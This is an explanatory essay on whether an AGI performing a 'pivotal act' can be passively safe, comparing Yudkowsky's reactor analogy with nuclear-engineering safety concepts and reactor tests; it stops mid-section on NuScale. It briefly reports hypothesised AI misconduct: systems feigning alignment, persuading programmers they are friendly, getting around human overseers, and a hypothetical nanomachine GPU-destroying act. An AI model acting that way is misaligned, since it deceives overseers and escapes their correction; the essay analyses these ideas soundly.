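# Can an AGI carrying out a pivotal act be called passively safe if it needs maintenance and oversight?

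## The claim that a running pivotal AGI is not passively safe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. People who fear AGI mostly worry that it will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue aims its developers did not intend and would reject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on this problem, bases the worry on three claims. First, a system can apply its intelligence to almost any goal, so an intelligent system will not necessarily be kind. Second, nobody yet knows how to make a system smarter than its developers pursue a goal they choose. Third, almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, improve itself and persuade its programmers that it is friendly. MIRI opens its edition of a text by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky with these claims, and this section is about one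 line of that text.

The claim comes from point 9 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He writes that "Running AGIs doing something pivotal are not passively safe", and he likens them to reactor cores that depend on "actively maintained design properties to not go supercritical and melt down". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April 1 of that year Yudkowsky had announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as a joke.

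He would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. So he isn't demanding perfect safety when he denies that such a system is passively safe.

### What a pivotal act is

A pivotal act is an action that stops anyone else from later building an AGI that destroys the world. Curing cancer would do great good but would not count, because another laboratory could still build the lethal system. Yudkowsky thinks someone must use AGI to perform a pivotal act while few developers have it. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. So a careful developer who builds only a weak, harmless AI does not reduce the danger, since a less careful one will build the strong version.

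His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train most AI. The AGI would design nanomachines and release them into the open world to find and destroy the chips. "I don't actually advocate doing that", he writes, and he calls the example a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. He chose it partly because he could disown it, since every pivotal act he knows of lies outside what people will discuss in polite politics, and he expects that to continue. He also uses it to test alignment proposals. When he asks how a proposal would help with a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world, in his experience either the system is too weak to do it or the proposal no longer makes the system easy to align.

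Yudkowsky also does not want a company to try this now. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reported in 2025 that he and his co-author Nate Soares thought even Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, should shut down. Point 9 is best read as a conditional claim about what a pivotal AGI would be like if somebody ran one.

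The term "pivotal act" was originally defined more strictly than its casual use suggests. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the older definition, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and complains that most people picked up the term from context without reading the article that defines it. *AGI Ruin* uses it in a narrower, more practical sense, to mean preventing the next AGI. MIRI's edition mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" without changing the argument.

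Many people reject the idea of a pivotal act altogether. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but objects to getting all of it from a single act by one person, institution or AI system. It argues that an institution willing to act that way does harm just by being that sort of institution. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight of the company's researchers recorded their views on Yudkowsky's list, and the need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. Someone who accepts all these objections to the plan can still ask whether an AGI carrying it out would be passively safe, as one of the eight researchers did.

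### Two uses of one phrase

Besides point 9, "passively safe" carries weight in points 5, 7, 10 and 13, and there it has a fairly steady meaning.

In point 5, Yudkowsky answers people who ask why developers can't just use AI for some task that seems harmless. He replies that the task usually either needs "very powerful cognition that is not passively safe" or won't stop the next developer from destroying the world six months later. His example of something harmless is a sponge, which is "very passively safe" but wouldn't stop that developer.

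In point 7, he argues more generally that there is no pivotal act an AGI could perform while weak enough to be passively safe. Nobody has found one, and he holds that anything able to prevent all other AGIs needs a great deal of power, so it cannot be "passively safe in virtue of its weakness".

In point 10, he argues that developers train a system by letting it make mistakes and marking them as mistakes, which they can't do if a mistake kills them. So they have to begin at a passively safe level of intelligence and capability, where the system's "currently-unaligned operation does not pose any threat". This is the closest he comes to defining "passively safe". In point 13, he adds that many problems of superintelligence will not naturally show up at "pre-dangerous, passively-safe levels of capability". His example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it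 is.

In all of these, the phrase means that the system is too weak to do serious harm even if it is misaligned. The test is whether anything terrible would follow if alignment failed completely. If not, the system passes, however badly its developers did their work. Nuclear engineers use the term differently, for a safeguard that works without outside power, signals or human action, whereas a sponge is safe without any safeguard.

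Point 9 starts from the opposite assumption, that the developers have succeeded. Yudkowsky writes that "the builders of a safe system", if one is possible, would have to run it where it could kill everybody or make itself even more dangerous. The system does neither because it "has been successfully designed to not do that". Although this AGI is assumed to be safe, it is not passively safe.

If "passively safe" means the same here as in the other four points, the denial is close to true by definition, because a system that can kill everybody is not harmless through weakness. The reactor comparison implies something more, that a strong system's safety depends on properties that something has to maintain actively. That does not follow from strength alone. One can at least describe a very capable system whose restraint, once built, needs no further attention, though whether anybody could build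 one is a separate question. In point 9 Yudkowsky gives no argument against such a system beyond the comparison itself.

The DeepMind researchers mostly responded to the part about capability. They headed point 9 "A pivotal act is a dangerous regime", and their summary leaves out the reactor. Two of the four comments on the point agree with conditions. A third mostly disagrees because of the pivotal-act framing, but explicitly accepts the sentence about passive safety and adds that people will probably run unsafe AGIs on non-pivotal tasks too. The fourth disagrees, arguing that people cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI, could end the period of danger without any AI having dangerous capabilities. The team listed point 9 among its most controversial, but none of these comments disputes or even discusses the idea that a pivotal AGI would need active maintenance.

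### Who or what does the maintaining

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "actively maintained" without saying who maintains the design properties. It could be the people running the system, the people who designed it, or the AI.

On the supervision reading, a pivotal AGI stays safe only while human operators watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Readers easily adopt this reading. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* paraphrases the point as saying that "we would need safety measures to ensure that it continues to be beneficial", as a reactor needs safety mechanisms against a meltdown. The summary added the "we" and the "continues", and even these don't quite imply supervision, since a safety mechanism can be automatic. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger thezvi accepts point 9 "for the combined human-AI system doing the pivotal thing" and remarks that one could imagine putting all the unsafe thinking into the humans.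 He treats the people as a possible source of the danger rather than as supervisors watching for it.

In point 9, Yudkowsky does write that the system's builders "would need to operate" it while it is capable of killing everybody, but he does not write that they watch it or step in. He attributes its restraint to how they designed it. The neighbouring points also count against the supervision reading. In point 1, he warns that events will not by default happen "on a timescale that makes it easy for us to react". In point 10, he writes that a much smarter AGI could probably get around humans merely by producing outputs for them to look at. Somebody who believes both things could still want people on watch as one precaution among several, but would hardly make them the main safeguard.

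The wording better fits the built-in reading, on which the designers gave the AGI a property that continues to hold under pressure, when the system is far more capable than it was in training and faces situations it never met there. The properties are "design properties", and the system "has been successfully designed", which puts the design work in the past. Point 10 also requires that a powerful AGI have an alignment property that carries over from safe training to dangerous work. But this reading explains the adverb "actively" badly, because a property that simply holds does not need active maintenance.

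Yudkowsky's later writing on reactors helps a little. He and Soares expanded the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* calls its five pages on how reactors work and why Chernobyl happened "particularly misplaced". In the book's online companion, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the reactor that Enrico Fermi ran in 1942, a heap of uranium and graphite under the stands of a university rackets court. Whether the chain reaction in such a heap grows depends on the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction grows if the factor is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi took the factor to 1.0006, and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes. Those fourteen doublings give an increase of 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 times, which matches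 the roughly 16,000-fold rise that Yudkowsky and Soares report. At a factor of about 1.0065, the reaction would have run out of control.

They credit the good outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics. He knew in advance where the margin lay and how to arrange the materials so that the reaction would slow down if the heap overheated. They think inspectors and rulebooks would have added little if the people using them had not understood the bricks. They add that if an unknown effect had pushed the factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could dump in the emergency cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, the people standing by would have been useless.

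All of this favours the built-in reading, with two reservations. First, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about the pile three years after point 9, so the passage is evidence of how Yudkowsky thinks about reactors but can't settle what he meant in 2022. Second, Chicago's safety depended on Fermi as an operator as well as on the design. He ordered the control rod out by twelve more inches, declined to go further and shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. The example also shows that point 9 is loosely worded, since a factor of 1.0006 is already slightly supercritical and the pile did not melt.

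The remaining reading is that the AI maintains itself. The only support for this in point 9 is the remark that the system could "make itself even more dangerous". An AGI that can rewrite itself or build a successor keeps its safe design only if it preserves that design through every change. The DeepMind team's summary of point 15 says that fast gains in capability may break many of the properties that alignment relies on, all at once. If the changes come faster than people can check them, only the AGI could keep those properties intact. This would give "actively" a real meaning, and it fits with the built-in reading, because the designers could build in a disposition that the AGI then has to exercise. But this reading is an inference, since Yudkowsky does not assign the job to the AI in point 9.

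The text most directly supports reading passive safety as a built-in property, though it also allows for an AGI that maintains the property itself. Readers add the idea of human supervision, perhaps because the reactor comparison makes them think of control rooms. A real plant stays safe through a mixture of physics, pumps, repairs and staff, and we can't tell from the comparison alone which of these an AGI would need.

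There are then two questions. The first is whether a system that needs maintenance and oversight can still be called passively safe. The answer may depend on the kind of maintenance or oversight, because a technician who tests a valve every year, an inspector who checks the technician's records, and an operator who has to open the valve during an accident all do different jobs. The second is whether any AGI strong enough for a pivotal act could do without these people, whatever we call it.

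## Passive, active and inherent safety in nuclear engineering

In the 1980s, nuclear engineers called their new reactor designs passively or inherently safe, often without defining either term and sometimes in ways that contradicted one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a meeting on the problem in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988. Two further meetings of consultants led to agreed definitions, which the IAEA published in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), also known as TECDOC-626.

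The consultants wanted definitions that matched ordinary usage and that an engineer could apply quickly, without a computer model. They also required that no definition let anyone describe the Three Mile Island or Chernobyl plants as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

### Inherent, passive and active safety

An inherent safety characteristic removes a hazard through the choice of materials or basic design, so it does not rely on a safeguard that could fail. The IAEA's example is a plant that contains nothing combustible, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else happens in an accident.

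Inherent safety also applies to one hazard at a time. To make a whole power plant inherently safe, its designers would have to eliminate the radioactive products of fission and the heat they give off, the reactor's capacity for a surge in power, and the energy released by high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions. The consultants thought this impossible for reactors of a practical size, so they advised against calling any plant or reactor "inherently safe" without naming the hazard.

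Where a hazard remains, designers add active or passive safeguards against it. An active safeguard needs something from outside when it operates, such as electricity, a signal or a push. A passive one relies on natural laws, the properties of its materials and energy stored inside it. A pump that uses grid power to push water into a hot core is active, and a tank that drains into the core under gravity is passive. The tank can still fail if a pipe cracks or somebody sabotages it, but not because the power goes out or nobody switched it on.

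The consultants also considered defining a passive device as one with no moving parts, but that definition needed exceptions. Everyone agreed that a rupture disc, which bursts to release pressure, should count as passive. Some members objected to including check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The group decided that "passive" should describe how a device works and that reliability was a separate matter.

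"Fail-safe" has a narrower meaning in nuclear engineering than in everyday use. A component is fail-safe if a particular failure leads directly to a safe condition, without a second system having to switch on first. The failure has to be specified. An electromagnet that releases a control rod when the current stops is fail-safe against a power cut, but not against a jammed rod.

The grace period is the time after an accident during which a safety function continues without any action by the staff. To calculate it, engineers have to specify which accidents they mean and how much radiation they will allow outside the plant. Some people had been calling plants with a long grace period "walkaway safe". The IAEA advised dropping that term because the public might think the staff could actually walk away, which nobody had meant. Stating the length of the grace period gives the same information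 without the misunderstanding. A plant with a grace period of three days may need staff to act on the fourth day, but engineers can still describe the safeguards that covered the first three days as passive.

### What a safeguard needs in order to act

Apart from fixed structures such as walls, a safeguard has a normal state and a safety state. The IAEA lists three things it needs: a trigger for the change of state, the power to make the change, and the means to continue working afterwards. The trigger is called "intelligence", but it can be as simple as a rise in pressure. A safeguard is passive if all three come from within the system.

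A spring-loaded relief valve meets all of these requirements using steam pressure alone. Rising pressure triggers the valve and lifts it against its spring, and the valve stays open as long as the pressure remains high.

The consultants then sorted passive safeguards into four categories, from the most self-contained to the least.

| Category | What the category permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No outside signal or power, no moving parts and no moving fluid | The metal cladding that seals in nuclear fuel |
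| B | Moving fluid | Water that circulates by its own warmth and carries heat from the core to a pool |
| C | Moving parts, with or without moving fluid | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | An outside signal to start the process, which then runs passively | Control rods that fall under gravity when an automatic trip releases them |

Category D borders on active safety, and the consultants set conditions for it. The energy to start the process must come from a store, such as a battery or a raised tank, and never from a running generator. The only active parts allowed are controls, instruments and valves, and a valve that starts the process must work with a single movement. Finally, "manual initiation is excluded".

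So a category D system may use a sensor to release the rods, but it may not rely on a person to do so. This partly answers whether a system that needs oversight can be passively safe, because a safeguard that works only when an operator notices the trouble and presses a button is active by the nuclear definition, however simple the button. The definition rules out relying on people to act during the accident, but it leaves open whether a safeguard still counts as passive if people must inspect or repair it beforehand.

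The consultants did not intend the categories to rank safeguards from best to worst. A category D safeguard can be a better choice than a category B one for the same job, and active systems allow much finer control.

### How heat can slow a chain reaction

Yudkowsky's reactor comparison treats two failures as one, a runaway chain reaction and a core meltdown. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), an unchecked excursion, or sudden increase in a reactor's power, can overwhelm the cooling equipment and melt the fuel. But the cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima melted after their chain reactions had stopped, so a core needs separate protection against each failure.

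The core's own physics can protect against a runaway reaction. Engineers describe how far a core is from a steady reaction by its reactivity, (k − 1)/k, where k is the multiplication factor that Fermi was watching in Chicago. Power is steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Reactivity is commonly measured in units of one hundred-thousandth, so Fermi's factor of 1.0006 corresponds to about 60 units.

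Temperature changes reactivity. For small disturbances,

reactivity = inserted reactivity + coefficient × temperature rise.

Suppose a control rod slips and adds 90 units of reactivity to a steady core whose coefficient is −3 units per kelvin. Power rises and the core heats up. After a rise of 10 K, reactivity is 90 − 30 = 60 units, so power is still rising, though more slowly. After 30 K, reactivity is 90 − 90 = 0, and the heating has cancelled the disturbance. A real core may overshoot and swing back, but it settles about 30 K hotter without any instrument detecting the change or any person acting.

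With a coefficient of +3, the same slip leaves reactivity at 120 units after a 10 K rise in temperature, 180 after 30 K and 270 after 60 K. The heat speeds up the reaction that produced it, so no rise in temperature brings reactivity back to zero. The power keeps rising until control rods or another safeguard stops it, or until the core breaks up.

The sign depends on the core's materials and layout. Two effects usually push it in the safe direction. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, explains one of them, Doppler broadening, in which the atoms in hot fuel move faster and so absorb more neutrons. The other is thermal expansion, which lets more neutrons escape from the core.

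This feedback is about as self-contained as a safeguard can be under the IAEA's three requirements, since the rise in temperature triggers it, drives it and keeps it going. But if the slipping rod added 900 units, the core in the example would have to heat up by 300 K to cancel them, and the fuel might not survive that.

### Heat after the reaction stops

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive fragments of split atoms continue to decay. Neither control rods nor a negative temperature coefficient can stop this, because both act on the chain reaction, and the decay doesn't depend on it.

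A textbook approximation by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives decay heat as a fraction of full power:

fraction ≈ 0.062 × [t<sup>−0.2</sup> − (t + T)<sup>−0.2</sup>],

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds for which the reactor ran beforehand. Take a core that produces 3,000 MW of heat, as a large power station's does, and that has run for a year. One second after shutdown, the formula gives 6.0 percent of full power, or about 180 MW. A day later, it gives 0.44 percent, or about 13 MW, which would still boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour.

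Duckett notes in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that conventional reactors rely on powered systems to remove decay heat. If the power fails and nothing replaces it, the fuel heats up until it is damaged. A core can therefore melt even if it has excellent feedback against a runaway reaction.

### EBR-II, April 1986

On 3 April 1986, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory turned off the cooling pumps of a working reactor, the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, and did not intervene. EBR-II was a small plant that produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. Its core, main pumps and heat exchanger sat in a tank of about 340 cubic metres of liquid sodium. Its fuel was a uranium metal alloy, which conducts heat much better than the uranium oxide in most reactors.

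In *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) describe bringing the reactor to full power and bypassing the automatic scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that would normally follow a loss of coolant flow. They then cut the electricity to the pumps, which took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop.

With less sodium flowing through it, the core got hotter, and its materials expanded and lost reactivity. Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* that the temperature peaked after about 90 seconds, then dropped far below that as the fission power died away. Sumner and Moisseytsev, in *Simulations of the EBR-II Tests SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R*, put the power in the second half of the test at around 5 percent. The engineers found no damage to the core or the plant.

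In a second test the same day, they stopped the secondary sodium loop, which carried heat from the tank towards the steam generators. With the loop no longer removing heat, the sodium entering the core warmed above its normal 371 °C. As it warmed, the reactor's power fell towards zero, and the sodium leaving the core never got hotter than it had been at the start of the test.

We can check this result against the feedback relation. Planchon and colleagues measured reactivity in dollars, where one dollar is the point at which a chain reaction can grow on its fastest neutrons alone. Going from full power to zero released 0.30 dollars of reactivity, and each 1 °C rise in inlet temperature removed about 0.0072 dollars. Cancelling the released reactivity would therefore take a rise of about 42 °C. Chang and colleagues report that power approached zero at 45 °C above the starting temperature.

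The results were good partly because of careful preparation. Earlier tests had shown that the peak temperature depended heavily on how slowly the pumps ran down. So the team upgraded the controls to keep each pump connected to its motor-generator set, whose spinning mass made the pump slow down more gradually. Even then, they calculated before the test that the hottest cladding could reach 802 °C, allowing for uncertainties, which was above the normal limit of 715 °C for foreseeable events. They raised the limit for the test after heating fuel samples in a furnace and running one fuel assembly hot in the reactor until it failed. A small auxiliary pump also ran on a battery. The IAEA allows passive systems to use both kinds of stored energy, but it places the part with a battery-driven pump in the lowest category of passivity.

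The team kept an automatic backup armed, which would have inserted the control rods if the core had overheated. They also cut the power to the rod motors, because their analysis showed that a rod driven out by a fault during the test could "easily overpower" the feedbacks and overheat the core. This is the case of 900 added units rather than 90. Planchon and colleagues call the reactor inherently safe for severe undercooling accidents, but that claim does not cover a control rod being driven out.

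EBR-II was also small, with 2 percent of the capacity of many commercial reactors, but Robert Avery, a senior Argonne scientist, said that the results would apply to larger ones (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Planchon and colleagues also expected this for metal fuel, but they thought a core with oxide fuel would respond much less favourably.

### The pebble-bed tests of 2023

The HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong, China, is a commercial plant with two reactor modules. Helium carries the heat away and graphite slows the neutrons. The fuel comes in balls 60 millimetres across, each containing about 12,000 coated uranium particles. The coatings are known to hold in fission products up to about 1,620 °C.

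The plant's core has a low power density, so its decay heat can pass out through the vessel by conduction, radiation and natural circulation, without a pump. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, the core produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth as much as a pressurised-water reactor, the most common commercial type. By the Way–Wigner formula, a module running at 200 MW would give off about 12 MW of decay heat just after shutdown and 0.9 MW a day later.

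In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University tested each module of China's demonstration HTR-PM reactor in turn, running it at 200 MW and then switching off the helium circulator and the feedwater pump. They published the results in *Joule* in July 2024. Duckett reports that the temperature first rose to around 900 °C, then dropped and levelled off, and that the engineers monitored the reactor for 50 hours. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the reaction and the temperature stabilised after about 35 hours. In World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation*, a Tsinghua spokesperson said that neither people nor emergency cooling systems had intervened.

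The HTR-PM results are strong evidence for passive removal of decay heat but much weaker evidence for passive shutdown. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by experts at the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, reports that the loss of power triggered a scram, which inserted the shutdown rods. The core's negative temperature coefficient helped to reduce the power, but because the rods were in, the tests don't show what it would have done alone. Some press accounts nevertheless give the impression that the chain reaction shut itself down. Nuclear Engineering International, for example, wrote that the reactors had "moderated their own nuclear reactions".

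The missing evidence comes from a smaller reactor in Japan. On 27 March 2024, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) ran its High-Temperature Engineering Test Reactor at its full 30 MW, stopped all the helium circulators and kept the control rods from going in. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the power fell nearly to zero within fifteen minutes and the fuel stayed below its limit of 1,600 °C.

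About fourteen hours into the test, the chain reaction restarted by itself. The core had been cooling, which reduced the negative term in the feedback relation, and xenon, a gas in the fuel that absorbs neutrons, had been decaying. The power rose briefly and then settled at about 1.2 percent (some 360 kW), where the heat produced matched the heat escaping. The core was stable and safe, but the reaction was still running, and somebody would have had to insert the rods to stop it. The vessel-cooling system was also in use during the test, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

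### Chernobyl

Twenty-three days after the EBR-II tests, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Graphite slowed the reactor's neutrons, while ordinary water flowing through tubes carried off the heat and absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed far fewer neutrons, so reactivity went up. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a bubble of steam.

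The feedback worked as in the +3 core, with steam in place of temperature. More power boiled more water, and the extra steam added reactivity, which raised the power again. Hotter fuel reduced reactivity, as it does in other reactors, but the operators were running the core at low power that night, where the steam had the larger effect. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods added reactivity for the first few seconds, because the graphite sections attached to them displaced water at the bottom of the core.

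In common Western reactor designs, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and cause fewer fissions, so the reaction weakens.

### Which cores the comparison fits

Yudkowsky's comparison describes the Chernobyl core well. The core was safe only while its control system and staff kept it within certain limits, outside which its physics amplified any disturbance. Its safety can fairly be called "actively maintained", and the reaction ran away when the core was no longer kept within those limits.

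The comparison only half fits an ordinary water-cooled power reactor. The reactor's feedback opposes a modest surge in power without human help, so it doesn't need constant attention to keep it from running away. But after shutdown, something must remove 180 MW of decay heat, and in most plants now running that takes pumps, power supplies and people. Few engineers would have objected if Yudkowsky had written only that such a core needs active measures to keep it from melting.

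The comparison fits EBR-II and the HTR-PM poorly, at least for the accidents engineers staged. Both reactors held enough energy and radioactive material to be dangerous, and their designs protected them when the pumps stopped. Neither design is safe against every accident, however. GRS follows the IAEA's advice and describes the HTR-PM as a reactor "with inherently safe characteristics" rather than an inherently safe reactor. Water leaking in from the steam generator could raise its reactivity and corrode the graphite, and a large inflow of air could seriously damage the core.

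A defender of the comparison could point out that the designers gave up power to get these properties. Dong (2025) writes in *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* that designers usually limit a pebble-bed module to about 200 MW to keep it inherently safe. More power therefore makes passive cooling harder in a single core, roughly as Yudkowsky believes more intelligence makes passive safety harder. But a 200 MW core could still do a great deal of harm without its coated fuel and its route for shedding heat, so it isn't safe merely because it is weak. Dong's institute also gets more electricity out of the design by connecting several modules to one turbine, which leaves each core as safe as it was.

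The reactors are therefore evidence against the general idea that a powerful and dangerous machine must be actively maintained to stay safe, but they don't show which kind of core an AGI would resemble. The engineers at EBR-II could find out which kind they had before they relied on it. They varied the coolant flow by 30 percent either way, measured how the power responded, and worked up through milder tests to the full loss of flow. Planchon and colleagues concluded that the small tests had predicted the results of the large ones very reliably. Yudkowsky expects the opposite for AGI, because he thinks many of the dangerous problems will not appear at safe levels of capability.

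## Whether a system that needs maintenance can still be passive

In nuclear engineering, a safeguard can need a good deal of maintenance and still be passive, because the term describes what the safeguard needs while it is doing its job. A relief valve that opens under steam pressure needs nobody at that moment, even if a technician replaced its spring the week before. The IAEA's consultants listed maintenance, along with design, materials and manufacture, among the things that affect the reliability of passive and active components alike.

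A working group of the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) took the same position in *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018). The group accepts that passive systems work without relying on operators, but it still expects plant staff to test them periodically, manage their ageing and track the measurements that show whether they are fit for use. It also warns that people can disable a passive system by mistake, for instance by leaving a tool inside it during construction or making an error during maintenance.

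A reactor core could still be passively safe in the engineers' sense even if, as Yudkowsky writes, it depends on "actively maintained design properties". Maintenance is also irrelevant to passive safety in his own sense, which is safety through weakness, since a sponge is harmless whether or not anyone looks after it.

### Upkeep, checks and supervision

Oversight of a system can mean any of three jobs. Upkeep keeps a safeguard working, as when a technician recharges a battery or refills a raised tank. Checking means finding out whether the safeguard would work, or whether the technician did the upkeep. Supervision means watching the running system and acting when it goes wrong.

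Engineers usually count both upkeep and checking as maintenance. The IAEA's *Maintenance, Testing, Surveillance and Inspection in Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) includes testing, inspection, servicing and repair in a plant's maintenance programme. These activities are meant to keep equipment as reliable and available as its designers assumed.

Of the three jobs, only supervision makes a safety function active. A relief valve will still open if the maintenance staff go on strike the day before an accident, but a safety function that depends on an operator pressing an emergency button won't start if the operator is on strike.

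A check makes a system safer only if somebody repairs the faults it finds, or shuts the system down until they are repaired. At a power station this is usually routine, but with an AGI the repair or the shutdown might be the hardest part.

Frequent upkeep can be hard to distinguish from supervision. Suppose a raised tank leaks so badly that somebody has to refill it every hour. It still drains into the core by gravity, so it meets the definition of a passive device, but its safety depends on people almost as much as a hand-operated pump's does. A tank that doesn't leak may stay ready for years without attention. The word "passive" covers both tanks, so anyone who uses it should also say how long the safeguard would stay ready without upkeep.

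### What happens when nobody tests a safeguard

A fault in a standby device can go unnoticed until somebody tests the device or needs it. Suppose that a valve fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and that technicians test it every t hours, find any fault and repair it at once. The chance that it fails between two tests is about r × t. On average the failure comes halfway through the interval, so the valve then stays broken for t/2 hours. Multiplying these gives the expected number of broken hours per interval, and dividing by t gives

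fraction of time unavailable ≈ r × t / 2.

If the failure rate r is one in a million per hour, testing the valve once a year (t = 8,760 hours) leaves it unavailable about 0.4 percent of the time. Testing it once every ten years raises that to about 4 percent. If nobody tested it, the chance of finding it broken after forty years would be about 30 percent.

The valve works the same way in all of these cases and never needs power or an operator. Neglect makes it less likely to be ready but doesn't make it an active device. A motor-driven pump with the same failure rate and the same tests would be unavailable equally often, so we can't use unavailability to tell whether a safeguard is passive or active.

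The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose instead that the yearly test misses one fault in ten and that the plant runs for forty years. The missed faults accumulate over the forty years and make the valve unavailable about 1.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.4 percent for the faults the test catches. Testing every month would hardly improve the total, so the plant would need a better test.

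Some passive devices are hard to test. WENRA gives the example of the squib valve, which uses an explosive charge to open and can open only once, so a full test destroys it. The forces that drive passive systems are also often weak. A check valve that opens reliably under a large pressure difference may not open under the small one that natural circulation produces. Gas that will not condense can also collect in a pipe and block the flow, a problem that engineers can usually neglect in an active system.

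A passive system can therefore fail while every part of it is intact. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status Report on Reliability of Thermal-Hydraulic Passive Systems* (2024) illustrates this by comparing passive cooling with an electric switch. A switch that fails three times in 1,000 presses is 99.7 percent reliable. To estimate the reliability of passive cooling, engineers first have to decide how long it must run and what counts as failure, and then rely largely on experiments and computer models. The agency thinks that passive systems have major advantages, including easier maintenance, but that their reliability can be difficult to demonstrate.

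*EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* (Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts can combine the two kinds of failure. They use failure rates and tests to estimate the chance that a part breaks. Then they run a model of the cooling many times with different temperatures, flows and other uncertain values, and count how often the cooling is inadequate. The system fails if either happens. If the parts fail 0.4 percent of the time and the cooling is inadequate 1 percent of the time, the total is about 1.4 percent, and testing the parts more often can reduce only the 0.4. In some of the studies reviewed, the treatment of uncertainty changed the estimated reliability by orders of magnitude. The guidance concludes that no existing method fully meets the need, and that regulators tend to look for wide safety margins rather than trust a precise number.

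### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, which could remove decay heat without a pump. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes in a tank of cold water, condenses, and flows back under gravity. On 11 March 2011 the condensers failed to save the core, mainly because of their valves.

Each condenser had four isolation valves, two inside the containment (the strong vessel around the reactor) and two outside it. The designers wanted the valves to close if a pipe broke, because the break could release radioactive steam. According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from Japan's government inquiry, a circuit measured the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend in the pipe, because steam rushing towards a break would increase the difference. If the circuit detected a break, it cut its own current, which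 made the valves close. But a failed battery also cut the current, so the valves would get the same command even if the pipe was intact. The inquiry calls this arrangement a "failsafe function".

The condensers started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake, and the operators stopped them about eleven minutes later. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) records two explanations. The plant's owner, TEPCO, said that the reactor was cooling faster than its limit of 55 °C an hour. Several operators told a parliamentary inquiry that the pressure was falling quickly and they wanted to check for a leak. After stopping the condensers, the operators ran only one of them, opening and closing one of its valves by remote control.

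The tsunami cut unit 1's remaining AC power at about 15:37, and the flooding also cut its battery power. The government inquiry inferred from the reactor's pressure readings that the valve the operators had been using was closed at that moment. So this condenser would have stayed off until somebody opened the valve, even without the failsafe function.

The crew could not remember whether they had left the valve open or closed, and the indicator lamps were dark. They also did not realise that the other valves would close when the power failed. Their emergency procedures assumed that the instruments worked. When some battery power came back, they opened two valves at 18:18 and saw steam. According to TEPCO, the steam then stopped, and they closed one of the valves again at 18:25. WENRA's working group later wrote that staff usually need continuous power to monitor a passive system, even when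 the system itself needs none.

Investigators still disagree about the positions of some of the valves. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the loss of power left them almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. The Nuclear Regulation Authority concluded that outer valves on both condensers had closed, but could not determine the position of the inner valves on the one the operators had been using. Motors drove these valves, so they could close only if the motors still had power after the detection circuit lost power. The authority thinks this sequence was possible but doubts that anyone can confirm it.

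The condenser was fail-safe against a broken pipe, because losing the signal closed the valves. Closing them was dangerous when the pipe was intact and the reactor needed cooling. These accounts contain no evidence that the natural circulation itself failed, but it could work only while all the valves were open, and keeping them open took battery power and an operator who knew their position.

### Boron in NuScale's reactor

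Reviewers found a different problem with a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale before any were built. Each module was to produce 160 MW of heat. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its emergency cooling did not rely on electrical power.

The reactor's water contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and limits the chain reaction. During emergency cooling, water boils in the core, leaving its boron behind, and the steam condenses elsewhere as nearly pure water. This water collects in the downcomer, the outer channel through which water normally returns to the core.

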